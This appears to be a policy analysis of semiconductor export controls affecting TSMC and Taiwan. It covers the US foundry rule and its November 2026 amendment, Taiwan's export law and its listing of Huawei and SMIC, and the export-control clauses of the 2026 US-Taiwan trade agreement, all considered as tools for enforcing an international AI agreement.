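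Authorized designers have not yet been through this vetting. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of the listed countries, mostly US allies, and have no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which it passes to BIS. BIS lists Taiwan separately from the country groups and calls all of these places "destinations", so it did not need to take a position on whether Taiwan is a state.

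Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer that has applied can count as authorized for only 180 days.

In either case, the designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). A chip above the limit is still controlled even if its designer is approved. Nvidia's H200, for example, is still controlled, although BIS trusts Nvidia to report whether its chips exceed the limit.

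A chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized can still avoid the restrictions if the company that packages it attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit is due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The packager must be either the foundry, working outside Macau and the embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved firms, which include ASE of Taiwan, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC.

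Nobody has to count individual transistors. For each die, BIS uses an approximation:

transistor count = transistors that fit in a square millimeter on that process × area of the die.

TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimeter. A 300-square-millimeter die therefore counts as having 27 billion transistors and passes. If the customer joins two of these dies in one package, the package counts as having 54 billion and fails. A foundry always knows the process and die area, whatever the customer tells it, but it needs the packaging firm to report how many dies went into the package.

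The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order, or at least forced TSMC to apply for a license. Sophgo is a Chinese company, so it could not have been an approved or authorized chip designer. Huawei's die was also well over the roughly 330 square millimeters at which a 7-nanometer chip reaches 30 billion transistors.

A better-disguised buyer could still have got through by setting up a design company in Taiwan or Germany, hiding its Chinese parent and claiming authorized status. The form that foundries must complete for authorized designers is meant to catch this. It covers whether there are doubts about the company's legitimacy, whether it appears on US screening lists, whether a freight forwarder is named as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot resolve is a red flag. A well-prepared front company could probably still give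 acceptable answers to most of these questions.

For much of 2025 and 2026 it was also unclear whether the rule was fully in force, because it relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing. According to Yee, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China's Communist Party, pressed BIS on 6 August 2026 to clarify that the foundry rule still applied.

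### What BIS removed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by amending the rule. It announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, on 16 November and put it into force three days later. In its summary, BIS says the amendments "reduce the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in places where AI chips need a licence.

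According to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), BIS no longer accepts a transistor count from either the foundry or an approved packaging firm if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of three groups of countries that include China and Russia. Nor does it accept one for designers in Singapore and the four other countries that the rule added to the licence requirement. The only pathway left for all these designers is approved or authorized status. 이 says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and dividing AI designs into chips that stay below the transistor limit.

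The table shows how different designers' chips could escape the presumption before and after the change.

| Designer and chip | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, any chip below the performance limit | Nvidia attests to the performance | Same |
| Taiwanese designer not on the approved list | Designer attests and TSMC reports the sales to BIS | Same, but from 2027 only for 180 days after applying for approval |
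| Singaporean designer, under 30 billion transistors | TSMC or an approved packaging firm attests to the count | Only if BIS approves the designer |
| Chinese designer, under 30 billion transistors | TSMC or an approved packaging firm attests to the count | No way left |
| Chinese designer, over 30 billion transistors | No way | No way |

The amended rule affects phone processors such as the XRING O1, which the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi designed and introduced in 2025 and TSMC made on a 3-nanometer process. The chip has about 19 billion transistors, so an approved packaging firm could previously have vouched for it. TSMC now has to treat a new order for it as an order for a data-center AI chip and get a US licence, even though everyone involved knows it is for phones.

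BIS now also requires foundries to look into any "direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by persons in Macau or the embargoed countries. It warned governments that if a country tolerates evasion, Washington may restrict imports from it, require more licences for chips going there or put companies on the Entity List. The rule could still change, since BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

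### How TSMC responded

TSMC almost immediately ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders on processes of 16 nanometers and smaller unless the customer gets a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter quoted in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. TSMC will generally offer these customers only its 28- and 40-nanometer processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Publicly, the company said it would comply with the new rules and does not comment on market rumours.

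The presumption does not cover the two older processes, but the performance limit applies to chips of any generation. That may be why TSMC also ruled out the memory and packaging that a customer would need to build an AI processor from older dies.

The same two people said TSMC's guidance calls for new, closer checks on where a customer operates, its parent companies and major shareholders, who will package the chips and how the chips will be shipped. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. TSMC is therefore looking for disguised Chinese buyers even in countries whose chip designers can still be authorized, since a careful front company would now go there.

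It is unclear how much business has stopped. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometer process before 19 November, two years after the Sophgo discovery, but Reuters could not verify how. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Samsung had also paused some shipments. It names Samsung's Chinese customers as ByteDance and Kunlun, the AI chip business of the search company Baidu. Some shipments to them continue, and the amounts are unconfirmed.

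The new controls also threaten supplies of chips for ordinary products, including phones, televisions and cars, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). An industry source quoted in 박's article expected Washington to license consumer phone chips but thought the delays could badly disrupt production. TSMC has also put shipments to some non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviews them, according to *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026). This is a weak source, a small site's summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

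These delays result from making the rule hard to cheat. A narrow rule for AI chips requires someone to judge what each chip is for, and Sophgo's order showed how badly wrong that judgment can be. A broad rule based on the manufacturing process and the customer's owners requires much less judgment, but it also covers millions of harmless chips, which a licensing office must then clear. BIS expected the 2025 version to add only 375 licence applications a year. An AI agreement that took the broad approach would need an office that could handle many more applications quickly, or governments would soon be under pressure to weaken the rule.

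### How a later check could find diverted chips

No customer check will catch everyone, so an agreement would also need a way to find diverted chips later. In 2024 two private companies, TechInsights and TSMC, did most of this work. TechInsights examined a die from a Huawei processor and could tell who had made it, but not who had ordered it or how many there were. TSMC could find those answers in its order records, but it had no reason to search them until it heard about the die. By then it was too late to stop the deliveries, and nobody could make Huawei give the dies back.

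Parties to an AI agreement could make such checks routine. An inspectorate could buy AI processors on the open market every few months, take them apart and ask TSMC to match each die to an order. This would be cheap compared with stationing inspectors in plants. The inspectorate could buy and dismantle the processors without Taiwan's permission, but it would need TSMC's cooperation to match the dies, because the records belong to TSMC. The method would work less well for processors that a company builds only for its own data centers and never sells.

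The quarterly reports that foundries already send to BIS are closer to what an agreement would need. For each authorized designer, TSMC must report the product names, the model numbers if it knows them, and the quantity of controlled or presumed-controlled chips sold that quarter. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, while many more design and package them. A treaty would have the same reason to put the duty on foundries.

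But the reports cover only authorized designers, so they leave out the chips TSMC makes for the biggest buyers, Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, which are approved designers. That makes sense if the purpose is to catch front companies. For an agreement that limits how many AI processors each country has, the approved designers' orders matter most, and BIS would have to extend the reports to cover them. This would not take a new system, because BIS has kept the power to impose reporting requirements on approved designers. The reports also go only to Washington, and other parties would want to see them or have someone they trust do so.

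Even complete reports would cover only chips. The presumption does not apply to finished computers, and a foundry has little way of knowing where a server goes after another company builds it. Catching smuggled servers depends on customs officers and prosecutors, including those in Taiwan.

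## Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC and its own export law

Taiwanese customs officers and prosecutors enforce Taiwan's law, which barely covers AI chips. Taiwan put Huawei on its own blacklist only in June 2025, almost five years after TSMC stopped supplying the company. In early December 2026, sending AI servers to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan.

Using Taiwanese law in an AI agreement would nevertheless have advantages. That law can cover anything that leaves the island, including chips bound for the United States, which need no US export licence. Taiwanese courts can also imprison people in Taiwan, whereas an American prosecutor would first have to get them into US custody.

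### How the permit system works

The *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), which Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs administers, starts from the principle that exports should be unrestricted. Article 13 makes an exception for strategic high-tech commodities, which require an export permit. Exporters must also truthfully declare who will use these goods and for what purpose. The ministry decides which goods belong to the category and which destinations are restricted, and it can change either list by publishing a notice, without a vote in the legislature.

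Taiwan takes most of its control list from abroad. According to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*, it bases the list on the guidelines of four groups of states that coordinate their export controls, though it belongs to none of them. The groups are the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses), the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons). In 2009 Taiwan adopted the European Union's lists of dual-use and military goods. Since 2004 it has also had a "catch-all" measure, which lets officials control unlisted goods if the buyer or the intended use looks dangerous.

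Taiwan copies these lists, so its controls have the same gaps. The United States acted alone when it adopted its limits on AI chips in 2022, so Taiwan did not pick them up through the European lists. In November 2025 the ministry proposed adding 18 items in three categories, which the Taipei Times listed as advanced 3D printing equipment, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers. AI processors and servers were not among them.

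The ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) set out how to get a permit. For example, a Taiwanese company that wants to send a controlled etching machine to a chip plant in Singapore needs an assurance from Singapore's government or the buyer about how the plant will use it. The company files this with the sales documents at the ministry's International Trade Administration. The permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. The company must keep its records for five years and, if officials ask, show them where the goods eventually went.

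A buyer who intends to lie can easily sign such an assurance. The regulations provide for a task force to investigate where suspect exports went and what they were for, but it would have to do much of that work in other countries.

A company with an approved internal compliance programme can get a single three-year permit covering many countries and buyers. The ministry can waive the permit altogether if the company is shipping to the United States or Japan and has checked the buyer against Taiwan's entity list. TSMC and the large server makers could presumably qualify, and American companies are the biggest buyers of AI processors. If an AI agreement used Taiwanese permits to count chips, the ministry would have to end the waiver for those chips.

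The act also grants powers beyond permits. Article 6 lets the ministry suspend exports to a particular country when treaties, UN resolutions or "international cooperation" require it, and does not require Taiwan to be a party to the treaty. Article 16 lets the trade authorities use quotas to carry out "pacts or agreements". So if an AI agreement capped how many AI processors each country could receive, Taipei might be able to apply the cap under existing law. However, a Taiwanese court could read these articles more narrowly, and the legislature would have to ratify a suspension under Article 6.

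Breaking Taiwan's export controls can bring up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about $92,500), or both, according to Global Sanctions, a website that tracks such rules. But only exports of certain goods to restricted areas can lead to prison. For other breaches, the ministry can fine a company or suspend its right to trade.

Taiwan treats China as a restricted area for only a few goods. A 2012 report, *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list*, described a ministry proposal to stop treating China as restricted except for exports of chipmaking machinery. The IEA's *Strategic High-tech Commodities* lists 12 kinds of equipment that Taiwan restricts for China, including lithography machines, etchers and ion implanters. At the time, Taiwan worried mainly that China would learn to make advanced chips, and few people expected finished processors to become the more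 sensitive export.

### What the June 2025 listing changed

Buyers on Taiwan's entity list face stricter export controls. On 10 June 2025 the International Trade Administration posted a new version of the list that included Huawei, several of its subsidiaries and SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes chips for Huawei. It made no public announcement at the time, according to the Taipei Times, and issued a statement only on 15 June.

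The update added 601 names, bringing the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The new entries came from Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and mainland China. The list also includes the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The ministry cited national security and the need to prevent weapons proliferation, and it drew mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries.

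The United States had told Taiwan for years that Huawei was helping China's military. With the listing, President Lai Ching-te's administration reached that conclusion itself, according to a Bloomberg report published in the Taipei Times as *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

Taiwanese exporters can still trade with a listed company if they get a permit first, but accounts differ on which goods need one. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), which summarizes the official statement, limits the requirement to controlled items. Some news reports say that any business with the listed companies needs a permit. The narrower version is probably closer to the law, although the catch-all measure lets officials ask for permits for other goods too. Customs officers enforce the requirement by inspecting shipments and blocking those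 without a permit, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on the update.

The listing had little immediate effect on Huawei and SMIC because TSMC and most other large Taiwanese suppliers had already withdrawn. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reports that most of the Taiwanese technology companies the Economic Daily News approached declined to comment but said they had already distanced themselves from Huawei or stopped shipping. Taiwanese makers of phones and network equipment may benefit from Huawei's difficulties.

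The listing may have mattered more for smaller firms. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that several Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip plants in Shenzhen for firms linked to Huawei. A Taiwanese permit requirement can cover such companies' equipment and materials even when those goods contain no American technology.

For TSMC, the listing mainly added a second legal barrier. If Washington dropped Huawei from its Entity List in a trade deal, TSMC would still need Taipei's permission to send Huawei controlled goods. But the barrier applies only to named buyers. It would not have stopped Sophgo's order, because Sophgo was not known to be buying for Huawei when TSMC made the dies.

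### The servers seized in May 2026

On 20 May 2026 a coast guard unit from Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, caught an IT business suspected of smuggling AI servers to China, according to the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times (2026). The servers came from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. The authorities detained the suspects for falsifying documents.

These were Taiwan's first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers, according to *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Straits Times, 2026), a longer version of the Bloomberg report. The authorities suspected that the defendants had already sent at least one batch of servers to Hong Kong through Japan. The official press release did not mention Japan or the earlier batch.

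Prosecutors relied on the false documents because sending AI chips to China without permission was not itself a crime. If the suspects had declared that the servers were going to an unlisted Chinese company, the authorities could have warned them that the sale might break US law, but could hardly have prosecuted them. Proving that someone falsified a document can also be harder than proving that a controlled server left without a permit.

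The table compares the treatment of four shipments from Taiwan in early December 2026 with what the ministry's plans would probably mean for them.

| Shipment from Taiwan | Taiwanese law now | Under the planned controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine to a Chinese chipmaker | Permit needed, prison possible without one | Same |
| AI server to Huawei | Permit needed because Huawei is listed | Permit needed, prison possible without one |
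| AI server to an unlisted Chinese company | No permit normally needed | Permit needed, prison possible without one |
| AI server to a Japanese trading company | No permit normally needed | Permit needed unless the ministry waives it |

Shipments through Japan would remain hard to police. If the ministry kept its waiver, a trusted Taiwanese exporter could sell servers to a trading company in Japan without a permit, and that company could then send them to Hong Kong. In July the legislature's legal bureau recommended applying controls on strategic goods earlier, to stop exporters from shipping them indirectly, according to the Epoch Times. This makes sense, since Taiwanese officials can do little about a server once it is abroad.

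Even so, controls on servers would fill a gap in the US foundry rule, which covers only chips. Taiwanese companies build many of TSMC's AI processors into servers before the processors leave the island. A Taiwanese permit requirement would cover those servers at the port, where an inspector could check their number against the exporter's declaration.

### The plan to control AI servers and chips

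People familiar with Taiwan's talks with Washington told Bloomberg that Taiwan would probably restrict sales of AI chips above a certain processing power to all customers in China, as the United States does. Taipei had not decided how much of the American policy to adopt. According to TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, the ministry responded to the report on 9 June 2026, saying it was still discussing with Washington whether to include advanced chips in its controls. The ministry updated the entity list again at the same time.

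Kung Ming-hsin, the economics minister, told legislators on 17 June that work on the legal changes had begun. He added that the national security authorities, the National Science and Technology Council and the finance ministry also had to agree, according to TechNews.

In October Kung confirmed that the ministry would put AI servers and advanced chips on the control list. Taiwan's Liberty Times (2026) reported that sending them to China would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, but that Kung gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* gave the maximum sentence as five years. Kung linked the plan to commitments in Taiwan's 2026 trade agreement with the United States. In November *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry intended to align Taiwan's rules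 with the US foreign direct product rule.

The controls had not taken effect by 7 December 2026. On 6 December, the ministry said it was "reviewing supporting measures" to expand its controls on advanced chips, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*. The ministry gave no details, but said it was working with the United States on cases of AI servers illegally reaching China through other places. Nvidia had said on 4 December that it was re-examining some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan.

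The controls are unlikely to start before February 2027 if the ministry follows its usual practice. It gave companies 60 days to comment on the 18 items it proposed in 2025. A draft published on 7 December with the same comment period would be open until 5 February.

Six months passed between Bloomberg's report and the December statement, and Taiwan still had no new rule. The delay came from getting several ministries to agree and settling the details with Washington. The law itself does not seem to explain it, since the act already includes the five-year prison sentence and the ministry can add goods to its list by notice. If Taiwan promised to apply an AI agreement through its export law, the other parties would do well to ask for the published control list before relying on that promise.

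### Limits on moving TSMC's newest processes abroad

Taiwan also controls where TSMC can use its newest manufacturing processes. Taiwanese officials have long wanted the company's most advanced production to stay at home, partly because they believe other countries are more likely to help defend the island if they depend on that production. In late 2025 they described the policy as "N-2", under which a plant abroad may use only processes at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. They had previously spoken of "N-1", a gap of one generation.

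The effect of the N-2 rule depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC's 4-nanometer process, which it uses in Arizona, is a version of its 5-nanometer process. That puts Arizona two generations behind the 2-nanometer plants in Taiwan, with the 3-nanometer generation in between. The 3-nanometer production due to start in Arizona in 2027 would comply only if TSMC's plants in Taiwan had moved to its planned 1.6-nanometer process by then and officials counted that process as a new generation. Officials could also treat it as a variant of the 2-nanometer process, because TSMC developed it from that process.

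The government can enforce the policy because large investments abroad need its approval. In 2025 the legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation to strengthen the government's power to refuse these investments or attach conditions on national security grounds. According to a post on SemiWiki, an industry forum, investments in mainland China fall under a separate law on cross-strait relations that restricts semiconductor manufacturing there. The government approved TSMC's plant in Nanjing in 2016 under a rule that kept the plant's process at least one generation behind Taiwan's.

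Criminal law protects the processes too. In 2022 the legislature amended the National Security Act to cover "national core key technologies", and the government's list includes methods for making chips at 14 nanometers and below. Stealing such a technology for China or another foreign power carries up to 12 years in prison. In April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, to ten years for stealing TSMC's data, as The Straits Times noted. Taiwan therefore punished the theft of TSMC's manufacturing methods severely while it had no specific penalty for sending China the AI chips made with them.

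The N-2 rule slows the spread of leading-edge production, so inspectors under an AI agreement would have fewer places to watch. But it keeps the newest plants in the one major chipmaking territory whose government cannot easily ratify a treaty. If the parties tried to get around this by waiting for TSMC to move its newest processes to Arizona or Japan, Taiwan's government could delay them for years.

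### The chip restrictions on South Africa

In September 2025 Taiwan showed that it could also use chip exports to put pressure on another government. South Africa, which has no diplomatic relations with Taiwan, wanted Taiwan's representative office to move from Pretoria, the capital, to Johannesburg. On 23 September Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to send South Africa 47 products, including many kinds of chip. It said South Africa's actions had harmed its national and public security. Taiwan suspended the requirement two days later, before it took effect.

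Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said shortly afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponize semiconductors but would have to respond if others harmed its interests, The Straits Times reported. Beijing criticized the restrictions.

Taipei did not need a treaty, a UN decision or American permission to announce the export restrictions. If a party to an AI agreement broke its limits, Taiwan could in principle stop that country's chip supply before an international body could meet. But the dispute behind the restrictions had nothing to do with smuggling or weapons, so other governments might worry that Taiwan would use its role in an AI agreement to win diplomatic concessions. They could reduce this risk by asking Taipei to commit in advance to the conditions under which it would stop shipments, and to supply chips on equal terms otherwise.

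The episode gives little reason to think Taiwan would enforce such a cutoff. Taiwan backed down in two days even though South Africa is a small market for its chips. Restricting a country whose companies bought tens of billions of dollars of AI servers would be much harder.

### Should Taiwan copy Washington's lists?

BIS has far more staff and intelligence for investigating Chinese companies than Taiwan's trade administration does. If Taiwan automatically adopted American designations, it could benefit from BIS's investigations, and smugglers could no longer look for buyers listed by Washington but not by Taipei. Taiwanese exporters, many of which must already follow US rules, would also have fewer differences between the two systems to track.

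In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), a Taiwan-based researcher argued that Taiwan should review the entities the United States listed before 2022 and close the gaps in its own controls, without adopting every American designation.

There is a good case for this kind of independent review. BIS has relaxed its controls on China more than once, in part after trade talks with Beijing. If Taiwan copied every such change, its rules would give an AI agreement no protection against a shift in American policy. Taiwan could treat the US lists as a starting point and keep a restriction for as long as the agreement required it, even after Washington had lifted its own. But Taiwan might not dare to do this, because it depends on American weapons, and a president who had just negotiated chip sales to China would not welcome a Taiwanese ministry that blocked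 them.

Taiwanese industry has more immediate worries. Shares in the server makers Gigabyte and Asustek fell by as much as 3.2 and 4.4 percent respectively in early trading on 10 June, after Bloomberg reported the plans. Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) says industry insiders told Taiwan's United Daily News that new restrictions were bound to raise compliance costs. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has reason to emphasize such complaints, but the restrictions would add costs, because a server maker would have to find out who was buying each machine and wait for a permit before shipping it.

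By December, the tighter US rules had led Gigabyte to put some server orders for Southeast Asia on hold until it got export permits, according to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site. Southeast Asia accounts for 20 to 25 percent of Gigabyte's server business. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which build servers for other brands, were assessing how the rules would affect their supply chains and delivery times.

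TSMC would probably lose less than the server makers. Customers in mainland China provided 7 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Global Times, and US rules already restricted the AI chips they could order. Taiwan's wider electronics industry has more to lose, because chips and parts for computing and communications equipment make up more than 80 percent of Taiwan's exports to China.

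Beijing's response to the 2025 listing was mostly verbal. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States and said this would ruin Taiwan's interests. The following month, China's Ministry of Commerce banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese entities. The ministry did not describe the ban as retaliation for the Huawei listing, and the Global Times article does not directly connect the two.

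In April 2026 China strengthened its defenses against foreign sanctions with rules that apply outside its borders. According to Yam News, Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warned that Taiwanese engineers in cities such as Shanghai could face a greater risk of enforcement action or exit bans when Chinese and Taiwanese laws conflict. A company might then have to choose between breaking Taiwanese law and putting its staff in China at risk.

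Beijing might object less to Taiwanese controls if they carried out an AI agreement that China had joined. It complains that the current plans serve Washington and single out the mainland, whereas controls under a shared agreement would also limit American buyers. Beijing would still resist any wording that treated the ministry in Taipei as the authority of a separate state. Taiwan could avoid part of that dispute by publishing the rules as ordinary changes to its own control list, without mentioning the agreement.

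## The 2026 US-Taiwan trade agreement and its export-control clause

Taiwan's economics ministry can tighten or loosen its export controls by publishing a notice. Other governments could rely on the controls more if Taiwan had promised another party that it would keep them. In February 2026 Taiwan made this kind of promise to the United States in a trade agreement that commits it to align its export controls with American ones. The agreement had not entered into force by early December.

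### How Washington and Taipei make agreements

The United States broke diplomatic relations with Taipei when it recognized Beijing in 1979. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act so that practical dealings could continue. Under the act, US laws that refer to foreign countries or governments also apply to Taiwan. The US government deals with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a private nonprofit corporation, and Taiwan's government deals with the United States through the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) in Washington.

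Officials from the two governments negotiate an agreement, the two offices sign it, and the State Department sends the text to Congress. These agreements have "full force and effect" under US law, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Selected Agreements and Other Instruments as of December 31, 2013* (2014). There is no depositary that could reject Taiwan, because each office notifies the other in writing when its side has finished its domestic procedures.

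Some agreements on the Office of the Federal Register's list come close to what an AI agreement would need. Between 1982 and 1985 the offices concluded five agreements on the "mutual implementation" of international conventions on safety at sea, pollution from ships, tonnage measurement and load lines. Taiwan has no seat in the UN agency that oversees those conventions. AIT and TECRO could sign a similar agreement to implement an AI treaty.

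The list also includes a 2004 declaration on posting AIT representatives at Kaohsiung, Taiwan's largest port, and TECRO representatives at some American seaports. In practice, American customs officers went to Kaohsiung to help screen containers bound for the United States, so Taiwan has already let foreign officials help check exports on its territory. AIT and TECRO have used the same form of agreement for nuclear cooperation.

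A bilateral agreement like this one binds only the United States and Taiwan. If Taiwan under-reported its chip shipments, only the United States could complain that Taiwan had violated it. Japan, the European Union or China would depend on the United States to share the data and press Taiwan to correct it.

Under Taiwan's Conclusion of Treaties Act of 2015, the legislature must approve treaties, but the government only has to inform it of other agreements. An agreement counts as a treaty, whatever its title, if it affects people's rights and duties, directly concerns important matters such as defence or the economy, or requires a change in the law. The Act also covers agreements signed by bodies that the governments have authorized, so signing through TECRO does not avoid it.

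An AI agreement that limited TSMC's sales would almost certainly need the legislature's approval. Opposition parties hold a majority there, so President Lai's government could not count on getting it.

### The clauses on chips

AIT and TECRO signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Chinese Taipei signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Although the signatories are unofficial bodies, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, attended the ceremony, according to USA Rice's *U.S. Reciprocal Trade Agreement with Taiwan Addresses Longstanding Trade Issue* (2026).

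The wording of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade between the United States of America and Taiwan* avoids the question of whether Taiwan is a state. The parties are the two offices, which act through their "designated representatives", the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) and the trade negotiations office of Taiwan's cabinet. Taiwan appears as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization. An earlier trade agreement between AIT and TECRO, in force since December 2024, used the same form.

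Most of the 2026 agreement deals with tariffs and market access, including long passages on beef and pork and a list of 39 cheese names. The provisions on chips are mainly in Article 5.2. All ten of its paragraphs impose obligations on Taiwan, and none imposes any on the United States.

Paragraph 1 requires Taiwan to maintain effective export controls, align them with the US controls in force, and ensure that nobody "backfills" or undermines them. Backfilling means selling what another country's companies may no longer sell. If Washington barred an American company from selling an etching machine to SMIC, a Taiwanese toolmaker could backfill by selling SMIC a similar one.

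Under paragraph 2, Taiwan must adopt new rules to stop the diversion of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and "advanced computing items" to "covered nations". The agreement takes the term "covered nations" from a US defence procurement law, which applies it to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The paragraph covers whole countries, so Taiwan could not satisfy it just by adding more Chinese companies to its entity list.

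Paragraph 3 requires Taiwan to align its export control rules with American ones, particularly the foreign direct product rule for semiconductors. Paragraph 4 requires Taiwan to enforce the rules through both administrative penalties and criminal prosecutions. Taiwan's planned prison terms for unauthorized AI server exports would help it meet this requirement.

Taiwan must also begin legal reforms so that it can use catch-all controls for national security purposes unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. Officials could then stop an unlisted chip from going to a suspicious data center even if nobody there was working on nuclear or chemical weapons. The reforms must cover intangible technology, such as a chip layout that an engineer emails to China.

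AIT and TECRO chose weaker wording for sanctions. Taiwan must cooperate and consult regularly with Washington "with a view to restricting" Taiwanese nationals' dealings with anyone on the Entity List or either of two US Treasury sanctions lists. Taiwan does not have to adopt any of these lists outright.

Article 5.3 requires Taiwan to review inbound and outbound investments for national security risks. Inbound reviews could help enforce the US foundry rule by catching Chinese investors who set up or buy a Taiwanese chip designer to place orders with TSMC. Outbound reviews already let Taipei keep TSMC's newest processes in Taiwan. But Taiwan promises in Article 6.1 to help its companies invest in American chip plants, so Washington might object if Taipei used a review to delay the introduction of a new process in Arizona.

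### What "alignment" requires

The agreement does not define "alignment", and Yee's October 2026 article considers what the term requires. Taiwan might have to copy the American rules, reach the same results with its own rules, or only help the United States enforce its controls. These readings would lead to different outcomes in some common cases.

| Case | Identical rules | Equivalent effect | Help with enforcement only |
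|---|---|---|---|
| AI server from Taiwan to an unlisted Chinese company | Taiwan adopts the US performance limit and requires a permit | Taiwan requires a permit or stops the same sales in another way | Taiwan needs no new permit rule but helps US investigators |
| Controlled chip to a company that only BIS has listed | Taiwan lists the company too | Taiwan stops sales that would defeat the US listing | Taiwan shares what it knows |
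| BIS relaxes a limit on sales to China | Taiwan relaxes its limit | Taiwan may keep a stricter limit | Taiwan's rules stay as they are |

Other parts of the agreement count against the strictest reading of the export-control clause. Taiwan must recognize US forced-labour decisions about particular companies and presumptively ban imports from them. When Washington restricts imports for security reasons and notifies Taiwan, Taiwan must take measures of "equivalent restrictive effect" against territories that both sides agree on. The negotiators therefore knew how to require Taiwan to follow US decisions closely, but they wrote nothing so specific about export controls.

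Helping with enforcement would not satisfy paragraph 3, which covers Taiwan's own export-control rules, because a separate paragraph covers enforcement. The most natural reading is probably that Taiwan must control roughly the same goods and destinations as the United States, but need only consult about individual buyers. An American official could reply that aligning one set of rules with another ordinarily means making them match. The two sides could also argue over the Chinese wording, since the Chinese text is equally authentic.

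The distinction matters most for blacklists. A Taiwanese company that deals with a buyer listed only in the United States may face American penalties but no liability at home. If alignment meant having the same blacklist as the United States, Taiwan would have to add every name missing from its own, including any that its officials thought Washington had listed by mistake. That would rule out the selective review of older US listings that a researcher suggested in comments to Focus Taiwan.

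It is also unclear how Taiwan would align with the foreign direct product rule. The United States needs that rule because TSMC makes its chips outside the country. Taiwan can require an ordinary export permit when the same chips leave the island, so it could match the rule's effect on Taiwanese exports without copying how it works.

Alternatively, Taiwan could write its own direct product rule, covering goods made abroad with Taiwanese technology. When TSMC begins 3-nanometer production in Japan, such a rule could require a Taiwanese permit to sell chips from the Kumamoto plant to China. The rule would become more useful to an AI agreement as TSMC built more plants abroad. But the Japanese government might not welcome Taiwanese controls on a plant in Japan, and the Taiwanese government would have difficulty investigating violations there.

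The economics ministry's November 2026 plan to align its regulations with the US rule falls between these options. According to Chuang, the plan is meant to prevent Taiwan from becoming a transshipment loophole for AI servers and advanced chips. Changing the regulations goes beyond helping American investigators, but the concern with transshipment suggests the ministry is thinking mainly of goods that pass through Taiwan.

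The wording creates a further problem for an AI agreement, because Taiwan must align with the US controls "in force", and BIS can change those controls. If BIS allowed more H200 sales to China, Taiwan's duty to restrict those sales would presumably shrink too.

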